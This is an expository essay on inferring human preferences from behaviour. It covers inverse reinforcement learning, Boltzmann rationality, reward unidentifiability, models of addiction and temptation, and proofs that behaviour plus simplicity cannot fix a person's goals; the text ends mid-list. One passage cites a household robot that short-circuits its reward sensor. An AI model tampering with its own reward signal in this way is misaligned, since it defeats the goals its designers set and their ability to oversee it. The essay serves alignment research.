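# Inferring what people want when behaviour is not enough: richer feedback and explicit assumptions about human rationality

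## Why behaviour leaves a person's goals open

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines infer what a person wants from evidence about that person, instead of from goals written by a programmer. The most plentiful evidence is behaviour, such as what people buy, click on, eat, or drive towards. Economists have been inferring preferences from choices since the 1930s, and computer scientists have been writing algorithms for it since about 2000. In both fields, the inference is difficult because what people do depends on their goals and on how well they pursue them, and an observer sees only the combined result.

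A man who smokes every evening may enjoy it, or he may be addicted and wish he didn't smoke. Both explanations predict that he will smoke every evening, so watching him on more evenings would not show which is right. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses nearly the same case, a daily smoker who regrets smoking, to point out that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still miss what that person values.

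For some purposes this hardly matters. A shopkeeper deciding how many packets to stock only needs to predict what people will buy. A machine that runs the man's household also needs to know what he wants, because it has to decide whether to reorder cigarettes or help him stop. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) makes a similar distinction. Imitating people can at best match what they already do, so a machine meant to do better for them than they would do for themselves has to learn what they care about. Shah adds in the discussion under the essay that this requires a good model of the mistakes people make.

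### The pieces of the problem

A *state*, s, is a situation the man can be in, such as being at home at nine o'clock with a packet in the drawer. An *action*, a, is something he can do there. His *policy*, π, describes what he would do in every state, with π(a | s) the probability that he takes action a in state s. His *reward function*, R, gives each action in each state a number, R(s, a), that represents how much he wants it. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns his reward function into his policy, including all his errors and biases.

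Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation between a planner, a reward function and behaviour as p(R) = π. Any planner-reward pair (p, R) that satisfies the equation is a candidate explanation of the man's behaviour. One candidate pairs a competent planner with a reward function that scores smoking highly. Another pairs a reward function that scores abstaining highly with a planner that addiction biases towards smoking. Both produce the same π, so an observer who learned π completely and could predict everything the man does still could not tell from π alone which candidate is right.

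### Assuming that people choose what they want

The oldest way to get from π to R is to assume a particular p. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest recipe for this *revealed preference* approach: X is at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y.

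Taken strictly, the recipe defines preference as the pattern in a person's choices, so the smoker prefers smoking, his regret has no bearing on that, and there is no puzzle. Most economists did not go as far as Samuelson. On the rival view, which the encyclopedia calls mentalist, preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a person can choose against their preferences. Value learning has to assume this can happen, because otherwise people would make no mistakes for a machine to help with.

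The recipe can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. The encyclopedia describes a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but who on the next visit leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest's choice between tea and home has reversed even though their tastes have not changed, because they learned something about the friend from the offer.

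Computer science adopted the revealed-preference assumption through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine finds, largely by trial and error, a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour is optimal, which adds long-range planning to the revealed-preference assumption. They also recognised that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward function that gives everything zero makes *every* policy optimal. Their remedy was to prefer the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose among the candidates, but it adds no evidence about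 the person.

The method has since been used on very large datasets. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Travellers, like everyone else, are not perfectly consistent, so most current work replaces "people choose the best option" with "people usually choose better options". The standard formula for this is *Boltzmann rationality*:

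P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)), where the sum runs over every available option b.

When an action has later consequences, the total reward expected from taking it replaces R(a). The *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose smoking gives the man a reward of 1 and not smoking gives him 0. With β = 3, he smokes on a given evening with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.95. With β = 1, the probability drops to 0.73, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. With β = −3, it is about 0.05, so he reliably chooses the option he likes less.

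*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives this formula in two ways. In the economists' derivation, the man always takes the option he most prefers, but his preferences vary randomly from evening to evening in ways an observer cannot see. In the machine-learning derivation, there is no hidden variation, and the man acts as if he valued unpredictability in itself. Kang shows that, under matching conventions, no record of states and actions could tell the two accounts apart. So even an occasional evening off could mean either that he had reasons an observer couldn't see or that he was acting randomly.

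Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from axioms. One requires that better options be more likely to be chosen, and another that the odds between two options not depend on which others are available. Pitis intends these as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people, and the guest with the tea violates the one about odds. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses another known problem, duplicate options. If smoking and not smoking are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If a second, identical packet of cigarettes is added as a separate option, the probability of smoking rises to two thirds.

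The formula is nevertheless widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of a model's answers, then use it to train the model.

As long as β is positive, the formula treats whatever a person chooses most often as what that person wants most. If the smoker smokes on nineteen evenings in twenty, the formula implies that he likes smoking. It allows for random slips but not for addiction. Evans and colleagues warn more generally that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from a preferred option, a model that allows only for random error may infer that the person never preferred it.

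### Units, and rewards that agree only in one place

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two ambiguities that remain even when the planner is known.

One ambiguity is in the units of reward. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. Under Boltzmann rationality, the same ambiguity appears between reward and β. The smoker's odds of nineteen to one fix the product of β and the reward gap at about 3, so a gap of 1 with β = 3 fits exactly as well as a gap of 3 with β = 1. The choice between them makes no important difference when predicting or assisting this one man.

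The other ambiguity can do damage. Two reward functions may recommend identical behaviour in the environment where the observer is watching and different behaviour somewhere else. The classic way to build such a pair is *potential shaping*, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

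R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. Φ works like a loan. The man receives it on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so it never changes which route is best.

Three states are enough to show this: the office, the tobacconist's and home. From the office, the man can take the direct street home or the shop street to the tobacconist's, and from there he can only go home. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 10 at the tobacconist's and 0 elsewhere.

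| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office, direct street | 1 | 1 |
| Office, shop street | 0 | 10 |
| Tobacconist's, on to home | 2 | −8 |

Going by the shop totals 2 under either column and going direct totals 1, so he should go by the shop in both cases. Under the original column he likes walking home with cigarettes, while under the shaped one he loves turning into the shop street and hates leaving the shop. If the tobacconist's closes and the shop street simply leads home, he should go direct under the original column, for 1 instead of 0, but still take the shop street under the shaped one, for 10 instead of 1.

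Fu, Luo and Levine identified this failure in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It arises because the table ties each reward to a state and an action. If the table had also recorded where each step ended, the bonus would have disappeared along with the shop.

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward function has |S| × |A| numbers, but a policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, which matches Φ's one value per state. Rawat and Rust give an extreme member of the family, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits any Boltzmann-rational behaviour perfectly, because it treats whatever people do as what they want to do.

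Economists often settle on a single set of rewards by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be too.

Observing the person in a different situation works better, when possible. Watching them on one evening after the tobacconist's has closed would separate the two columns. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be worth a little too. Moving the walls can reveal that y has value, because the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. They proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will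 can recover any reward function that is not constant, up to units and to any desired accuracy, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) similarly shows that, for agents who choose noisily, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

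### Errors of unknown kind

Both results assume that the observer knows how the person's goals lead to their actions. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues allow noise of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann studied the case where the observer does not know how the person errs, and found a third kind of ambiguity, which observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove.

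Under the Boltzmann formula, opposite goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to the man and β is 3. If smoking were instead worth −1 and β were −3, the two minus signs would cancel and the odds that he smokes would be the same. This holds in every environment, so rearranging the streets or shops would not help an observer distinguish a sensible man who likes cigarettes from one who hates them and tends to choose what he likes least.

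The perverse man is implausible, but the addicted man is believable and raises the same difficulty. If the price of cigarettes doubles and he keeps buying them, he may like them a great deal, or he may be strongly addicted. If a free clinic opens and he stays away, he may be content to smoke, or the habit may govern that decision too. If he does go, he may want to quit, or he may be giving in to his family against his own wishes. Each observation adds a line to π, and each explanation can accommodate it by adding a line to p.

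New situations can still help an observer who already knows how the man is irrational. If the observer knew that his only failing was to overweight immediate pleasure, seeing whether he pays in advance to keep cigarettes out of the house would be very informative. But that knowledge would have to come from something other than his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that favouring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify a person's goals.

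Inferring a person's goals requires information about the planner that does not come from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a goal or an error, which nobody could deduce from observation alone.

We could ask the man what he wants, but saying "I wish I could stop" is also behaviour, and a full account of his policy already includes what he would say and to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat such answers as verbal behaviour, like any other behaviour, or as reports from someone with privileged access to his own mind. They help here only if we treat them as reports, which means assuming that the man is more reliable when he talks about his life than when he lights a cigarette. Responding to a proposal of this sort, Shah pointed out that it assumes anything people do might be a mistake,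 except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this was better than most such models of error but could still be wrong, since people can also be mistaken about how they want their lives to go.

Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires a claim about where people go wrong, or about which of their actions and words to trust over the others. That claim needs support beyond its fit to behaviour, because rival explanations fit equally well.

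## Writing known human errors into the model

The oldest way to give a computer a model of how people choose and where they go wrong is to write it by hand. The computer then uses that model to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Economists did this first, starting with a model in which people make almost no mistakes.

### What econometricians fix in advance

*Dynamic discrete choice* models are the econometric counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person who picks one of a few actions in each period to maximise expected reward over time, knowing that today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. As in the economists' derivation of the Boltzmann formula, the person also has temporary reasons, unseen by the economist, for or against each action.

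Economists want to know the rewards so they can predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past data could not show what a cut would do.

Under the usual assumption about the hidden reasons, a policy reveals this much:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person expects from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, measured in units set by the size of the hidden reasons. So behaviour gives differences between totals, and the economist has to break those totals down into the rewards of single actions. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, were among those who showed that these rewards can't be uniquely determined unless the economist fixes several things first.

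A small example shows how much an economist has to assume. Suppose that each evening the smoker is either craving or calm, and either smokes or abstains. If he smokes tonight, he will be craving tomorrow, and if he abstains, he will be calm. An economist who watches him for long enough learns two numbers: how often he smokes when craving and how often he smokes when calm. But there are nine unknowns: four rewards (two actions in each of two states), four beliefs about how likely each action is to leave him craving tomorrow, and the discount factor γ. The distribution of his hidden reasons is also unknown.

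Economists usually remove the four beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the man's beliefs match what happens. They set γ to a conventional value and assume the distribution of hidden reasons that yields the Boltzmann formula. That leaves four unknown rewards and only two observations, so they also set the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, here abstaining. The two observations then determine the two remaining rewards exactly.

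Suppose he smokes on 95 per cent of craving evenings and 50 per cent of calm ones. Let D be how much better off he is starting an evening craving instead of calm. Abstaining leads to a calm tomorrow from either state, so the model gives

D = R(craving, abstain) − R(calm, abstain) + ln(0.50 / 0.05),

and the reward for smoking in a state is the log-odds that he smokes there, plus the reward for abstaining there, minus γD. The table sets the reward for abstaining when calm to 0 and varies the other two assumptions.

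| Assumed γ | Assumed reward for abstaining while craving | Inferred reward for smoking when calm | Inferred reward for smoking while craving | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −2.07 | 0.87 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | −3 | 0.63 | 0.57 | −0.70 |

Every row reproduces the 95 and 50 per cent exactly. If γ is 0, he ignores the future and enjoys a cigarette only when he craves one. If γ is 0.9 and abstaining is painless, he dislikes smoking when calm but does it half the time because it leads to an evening of craving, when he will enjoy it. If withdrawal is painful, he mildly likes smoking on any evening and would be better off without the craving. A machine should help him avoid cravings only in this last case, but it cannot tell from his behaviour which case he is in.

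Some reference actions are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 model of people reading serialised fiction, in which the reference action is to stop reading and leave. A reward of zero is believable for leaving, but there is no similarly natural value for going without a cigarette.

Economists can also do the reverse and assume the goal to learn about the error. In a study of professional tennis that the survey describes, economists assumed that a server wants only to win the game, which is reasonable because everyone knows the goal in tennis. They could then infer what each server believed about the chances of different serves, and they attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

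Apart from such cases, the person in these models makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust accept that this cannot be literally true, since a program now beats every human at chess. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly.

### Welfare from choices that conflict

Welfare economists have had to deal directly with imperfect choosers, because they advise on what would be good for people who make contradictory choices. For example, a smoker may say each morning that he doesn't want cigarettes in the house that night, then go out and buy some at nine that evening.

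In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a rule for judging which options are better for a person when their choices are inconsistent, without a theory of how the person thinks. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time of choosing or the order of items on a menu. Option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person sometimes chooses each when both are available, the rule ranks neither above the other.

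Inconsistent choices can form a cycle, as when someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, and an adviser who followed them would give circular advice. Bernheim and Rangel proved that their ranking never contains a cycle, provided that the record includes a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose it did, and the person was offered all the options in the cycle at once. They would have to choose one while the option ranked above it was available, but the rule ranks one option above another only if the lower one is never chosen when both are available. They also proved that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

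The rule often fails to rank the options. In the morning, the smoker chooses an evening without cigarettes, but at night he chooses to smoke, so the rule can't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst remove some choices from the record before applying the rule. Abstaining is then better for the smoker if the analyst removes the night choices, and smoking is better if the analyst removes the morning ones.

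Either removal can be defended. The argument for the morning's decision is that someone choosing in advance is not affected by the impulse. But that decision may be too intellectual, and someone choosing in the moment appreciates the reward properly. They write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," so the normative assumption is now made in deciding what to delete.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a test by which a choice is suspect if the circumstances impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out the course of action they desired. The last ability is the one that matters for addiction, and judging whether it was impaired requires knowing what the man desired.

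Infante and colleagues go further, arguing that economists who correct choices in this way picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to undo the distortion. Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe that the inner agent exists. They point to an experiment in which one group of students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while another group received the mug and could sell it back for the same sums. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It is hard to see how owning the mug for a few minutes could justify the difference, so something seems irrational, but that does not show which price is mistaken or that there is a true price at all.

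They also ask whether someone with perfect intelligence, memory and self-control would still be influenced by where a cake stood on a cafeteria counter, given that ordinary customers tend to take whatever is at the front. Being drawn to the cake at the front may not be an error of reasoning, so better reasoning might not remove it. They allow that some choices are uncontroversially mistakes, such as a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity, because those choices can be compared with an objective ranking.

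Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that correcting choices does not require an inner agent. An economist can set conditions on which preferences count, such as accurate information and a minimum of consistency, without claiming that any part of the mind already holds those preferences. He uses Bernheim and Rangel's method as his example. In a later version, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information the person had, and the person would have chosen differently without that misdescription. This definition does not refer to hidden preferences. When no such mistake explains why choices conflict, the method leaves the matter open or gives a range, which for the mug would presumably be about $3 to $7.

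The reply succeeds against the charge of bad psychology, but it helps less with the smoker, who may know exactly what cigarettes do to him and buy them anyway. Under Bernheim's narrow definition he has made no mistake, so his morning and evening choices both count and the ranking remains unsettled. A wider definition that counts loss of self-control as a mistake would settle it, but someone would have to decide that the evening choice was the loss of control. Fumagalli grants that such reconstructions usually depend on value judgements about welfare, but attributes this to the concept of welfare rather than to a particular fault in the method.

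### Temptation and false belief inside the planner

Unlike Bernheim and Rangel, computer scientists wrote down a theory of how people make decisions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose 2015 paper is the source of the regretful smoker example, built planners that make specific human errors, then inferred people's goals and errors together.

Their account of temptation uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The number k measures how strongly the person favours the present. Under this formula, unlike with a constant discount factor, people can change their minds as time passes. With k = 1, a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 5 today and a reward of 16 the day after is worth 5.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. When tomorrow comes, the smaller reward is worth its full 10 and the larger one is worth 8, so the person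 takes the smaller one.

Evans and colleagues distinguished two kinds of people who discount like this. *Naive* planners wrongly expect to stick to today's plan. *Sophisticated* planners foresee that they would give in to temptation, so they plan to avoid it. To represent false beliefs, the model gives the planner its own probabilities for facts about the world, which may be wrong, and the planner chooses according to those. The observer starts with a range of possible goals, beliefs and values of k, works out how a planner with each combination would behave, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh the combinations by how well they fit the person's observed choices.

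Their main example is a person walking through a neighbourhood to find a meal, where the options include a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The walker passes the nearer doughnut branch and then eats at the farther one, which is on the way to the café. No steady preference explains this well, since someone who wanted doughnuts would have stopped at the nearer branch. The choice makes sense if the walker is a naive planner who set out for the café and gave in at the last moment, or if the walker wanted doughnuts all along but wrongly believed that the nearer branch was shut. A sophisticated planner who wants to eat at the café takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. An observer who allows only for random error would have to attribute that detour to chance.

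The researchers showed people the same walks and asked them to explain them. Like the model, the participants explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and their answers suggested that they allowed for these departures when judging what the walker wanted. This is good evidence that the model captures how people interpret one another, but weaker evidence that either the people or the model inferred the walker's goals correctly, because the walker was imaginary and nobody could check.

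In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans gave the example of a woman who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. Once she has done the work, she later receives a reward R, with a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the last day to do it. A fully rational person would work on the first day or never, so an observer who assumes she is rational apart from random slips grows steadily more certain that she doesn't care about the paper. After six days, this observer is very confident that R is too small to justify the work. When she does finish, the observer can explain her behaviour only by concluding that her choices are extremely random, and the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

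The inferred reward depends on the assumed size of the bias as well as its presence. Let R be how much she wants the paper done relative to how much she minds the work, and let k be her impatience. Suppose the reward arrives the day after she works, and ignore the penalty for delay. On any day, working is worth −1 + R/(1 + k) to her, and planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/(1 + k) + R/(1 + 2k). A naive planner puts the work off whenever R is below 1 + 2k. On the last day, when waiting would mean losing the reward, she works if R is above 1 + k. If she delays for eight days and works on the ninth, R is therefore between 3 and 5 if k is 2, and between 5 and 9 if k is 4. An observer who assumes she is more impatient will infer from the same behaviour that she wants the paper done more.

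Her other choices could narrow down k, as long as hyperbolic discounting is what delays her. If she puts the work off because she is afraid of what her readers will say, the inference will still return values for k and R, but both will be wrong. A hand-written list of errors can include only those that someone has already described, so researchers in 2019 tried to have the machine learn the errors from data.

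### When more situations do not help

Steinhardt and Evans had a more general worry about models of this kind, which they illustrated with a smoker called Bob. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about his health, or believe he would start again whatever happened. They thought a machine helping Bob should still not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and that holding back would not be paternalism, because Bob's smoking across all these situations does not show that he values it.

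The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. An algorithm that looks for the reward function that best predicts behaviour would therefore not discover what Bob values, even with endless data from random hypothetical situations. People who know Bob may well reach a different conclusion by drawing on experience of addiction and a sense of what people care about. Steinhardt and Evans doubted that anyone could easily turn this knowledge into formal assumptions.

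Anyone who defines preference by choice, as Samuelson did, can deny that the algorithm failed in Bob's case. On that view, it inferred his preferences correctly, and his belief that he would rather not smoke is only an opinion about himself.

The argument applies to algorithms with a standard planner, one that pursues its goals with only random slips. An algorithm with a planner for addiction could infer that Bob does not value smoking, but only because someone had listed addiction as an error. The inference would depend on that person's judgement about when a strong and lasting desire is an addiction.

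Designers also cannot simply try several hand-written models and keep the one that predicts best. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details about the plan can easily score lower. But if a short cut appears, the first model fails badly, because it predicts that the person will ignore the short cut and carry on with the task. Small errors in the model of the human can therefore cause large errors in the inferred goal, and later work has tried to bound those errors.

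Even the data contain assumptions. If a passenger attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, someone has to decide whether the blow counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values. That decision has to come before an algorithm can learn from video of the fight, because the video doesn't show the mental process that would settle the question.

### People who are still learning

All these planners stay the same while the observer watches. Real people also make mistakes because they have not yet found out what they like, and they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treated the early choices as informed preferences would misjudge this person's taste.

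In their model, the *learner* makes repeated choices and sees the reward after each one. The *predictor* sees the choices but never the rewards, and has to estimate the learner's reward function as it goes along. What the predictor can recover depends on how the learner is assumed to improve.

The weaker of their two assumptions is that the learner has *no regret*. Regret here is the gap between the total reward the learner collected over T rounds and the total from making the single best choice every time:

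regret(T) = T × R(best action) − Σ R(action chosen in round t)

A no-regret learner may make any number of mistakes early on, as long as the regret per round shrinks towards zero. A predictor can easily recover the best action for such a person by guessing that it is whatever they did last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner's regret. When the learner moves between several situations, the predictor keeps a separate guess for each, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

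The predictor cannot recover the reward function itself, and a single example is enough to prove it. Suppose someone picks thrillers in every round. This person has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but also has none if all kinds of film are equally good. The behaviour is identical, so the predictor must give the same estimate in both cases. That estimate must be wrong in at least one of them, by a fixed amount that does not shrink however many films the person watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that observing a no-regret learner can in general show what the person likes best, but not how much they like anything else.

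That is enough for picking tonight's film, but it doesn't help if all the thrillers disappear from the catalogue, because the predictor gives no information about what the person would like second best. The researchers similarly say that knowing only the best action might not be very useful in practice, and that one may want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

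Their stronger assumption is that the learner is Boltzmann-rational. The learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a known β, using their current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the true rewards over time. The learner therefore keeps choosing the less rewarding options occasionally, and chooses the better ones among them more often, so the predictor can rank these options too. To estimate the differences in reward, the predictor counts how often the learner has chosen each option, takes logarithms and divides by β. Suppose someone's viewing settles at 70 per cent thrillers, 20 per cent comedies and 10 per cent westerns. With β = 1, the reward for thrillers exceeds that for comedies by ln(70/20), or about 1.25, and the reward for comedies exceeds that for westerns by ln(20/10), or about 0.69.

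Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that once the learner has tried every option at least once, the average error of this method goes to zero with high probability. If the learner's total error grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the predictor's grows only slightly faster. The method needs a convention for the zero point of the reward scale. When choices have later consequences, the method recovers the long-run value of each action, Q, and the predictor must still separate the immediate reward from the rest of that value.

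The viewing record has not changed, so the additional knowledge comes entirely from the additional assumption. The Boltzmann formula treats the frequency of each lapse from thrillers as a measurement of preference. But if the person watches westerns only when a friend visits, the share of westerns in the record measures how often the friend comes. The researchers acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits of human rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate every reward exactly. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

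Both kinds of learner also end up favouring what is best for them. The no-regret learner's average loss shrinks to zero, and the Boltzmann-rational learner, who keeps making random mistakes, still comes to pick the best option more often than any other. If a man who has smoked every evening for thirty years is a no-regret learner, then smoking is his best action, and the predictor is right to recommend it. The predictor could conclude otherwise only if it were given the assumption that someone can choose the worse option every evening for thirty years, and the information that this man has done so.

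## The 2018 proof that behaviour and simplicity are not enough

A hand-written model of human error works only if someone has listed the right errors. A designer might hope to avoid listing them by collecting enough behaviour and having a computer find the planner-reward pair that best explains it. In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this idea with the practical obstacles removed. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open.

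The table is already perfectly accurate, so greater accuracy would not help. The machine needs a model of error to identify which parts of the behaviour to ignore, so Christiano called that model "the main affair". He doubted that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this difficulty in a set of theorems, which they presented in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They too assumed that the observer knows the person's complete policy.

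### Any goal fits any behaviour

In their model, rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy assigns one action to each state, and a planner is any function from reward functions to policies. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

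So in one compatible pair the smoker's only goal is to give up smoking, and in another it is to collect stamps. A planner that responds to every goal but one can also fit his behaviour, which meets the objection that something that ignores its goal is not really a planner. Such a planner pursues every reward function perfectly except the one for collecting stamps, for which it returns the smoker's policy.

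The gap also shows up in the probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer using Bayes' rule would calculate

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p.

This requires P(p), the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour. Treating all planners as equally likely does not help. Suppose there are two situations with two possible actions in each, which makes four possible policies, and the observer is considering a finite list of reward functions. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners return the policy the observer saw. Every reward function therefore explains the behaviour equally well, and seeing it does not change the observer's opinion of which reward function is correct.

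Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In their version, the behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be.

### What the uncertainty can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine that cannot tell which goal is right cannot rely on finding a course of action that turns out tolerably under all of them. They used a proof from a related problem, that of machines whose reward signal may be wrong, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

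A machine's regret, as with the learners in the last section, is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose a household machine decides on each of ten evenings whether to supply the smoker with cigarettes. Under reward function A, an evening with cigarettes is worth 1 and an evening without them is worth 0. Under reward function B, these values are reversed. If the machine supplies cigarettes on k evenings, its regret is 10 − k under A and k under B. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The machine therefore cannot guarantee a regret below half the worst possible, which is 10.

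The general proof uses the same trick. It pairs a reward function R, whose values lie between 0 and 1, with its mirror image, 1 − R. A policy that earns a total of G under R over t steps earns t − G under 1 − R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R. The highest total under 1 − R is then t − m, so the policy's regret is M − G under R and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under 1 − R. These regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so one of them must be at least half of that.

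Everitt and colleagues reverse both R and the fault in the sensor, which leaves the readings unchanged, so the robot cannot tell R from its mirror image. For a person, the planner, meaning the way they pursue their goals, takes the place of the sensor. Reversing both the goals and the planner leaves the person's behaviour unchanged.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later version of the theorem that measures regret as a share of the value at stake. When the possible reward functions include enough pairs of opposites, every policy again risks losing at least half of that value. In an example with two states, a machine can do no better than alternate between them.

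This is a bound on the worst case, and it depends on treating the mirror image, in which the smoker hates cigarettes and reliably does the opposite of what he wants, as a real possibility. A machine that gave this only a tiny probability would expect to lose very little by ignoring it, but it could not get that probability from his behaviour. Everitt and colleagues did not find their own result surprising, since they had allowed every possible fault in the sensor. They then assumed that the readings are reliable in certain states, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory. The equivalent for humans would be a list of situations in which people choose well.

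In the reviews that NIPS (2018), now NeurIPS, published with the paper, one reviewer thought this part added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the new and important part.

### Three pairs that fit too easily

Theorems showing that nothing can be learned without assumptions are common in machine learning, and the usual response is to prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but a scientist will draw the line. Perhaps a machine could likewise reject the stamp-collecting smoker as a contrived explanation.

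Armstrong and Mindermann tested this hope by constructing three pairs that are very simple but useless as accounts of what someone wants. They call them *degenerate*:

- The *indifferent planner* follows the person's policy whatever the reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for doing whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
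- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is −R_π. The person hates everything they do and gets every decision wrong.

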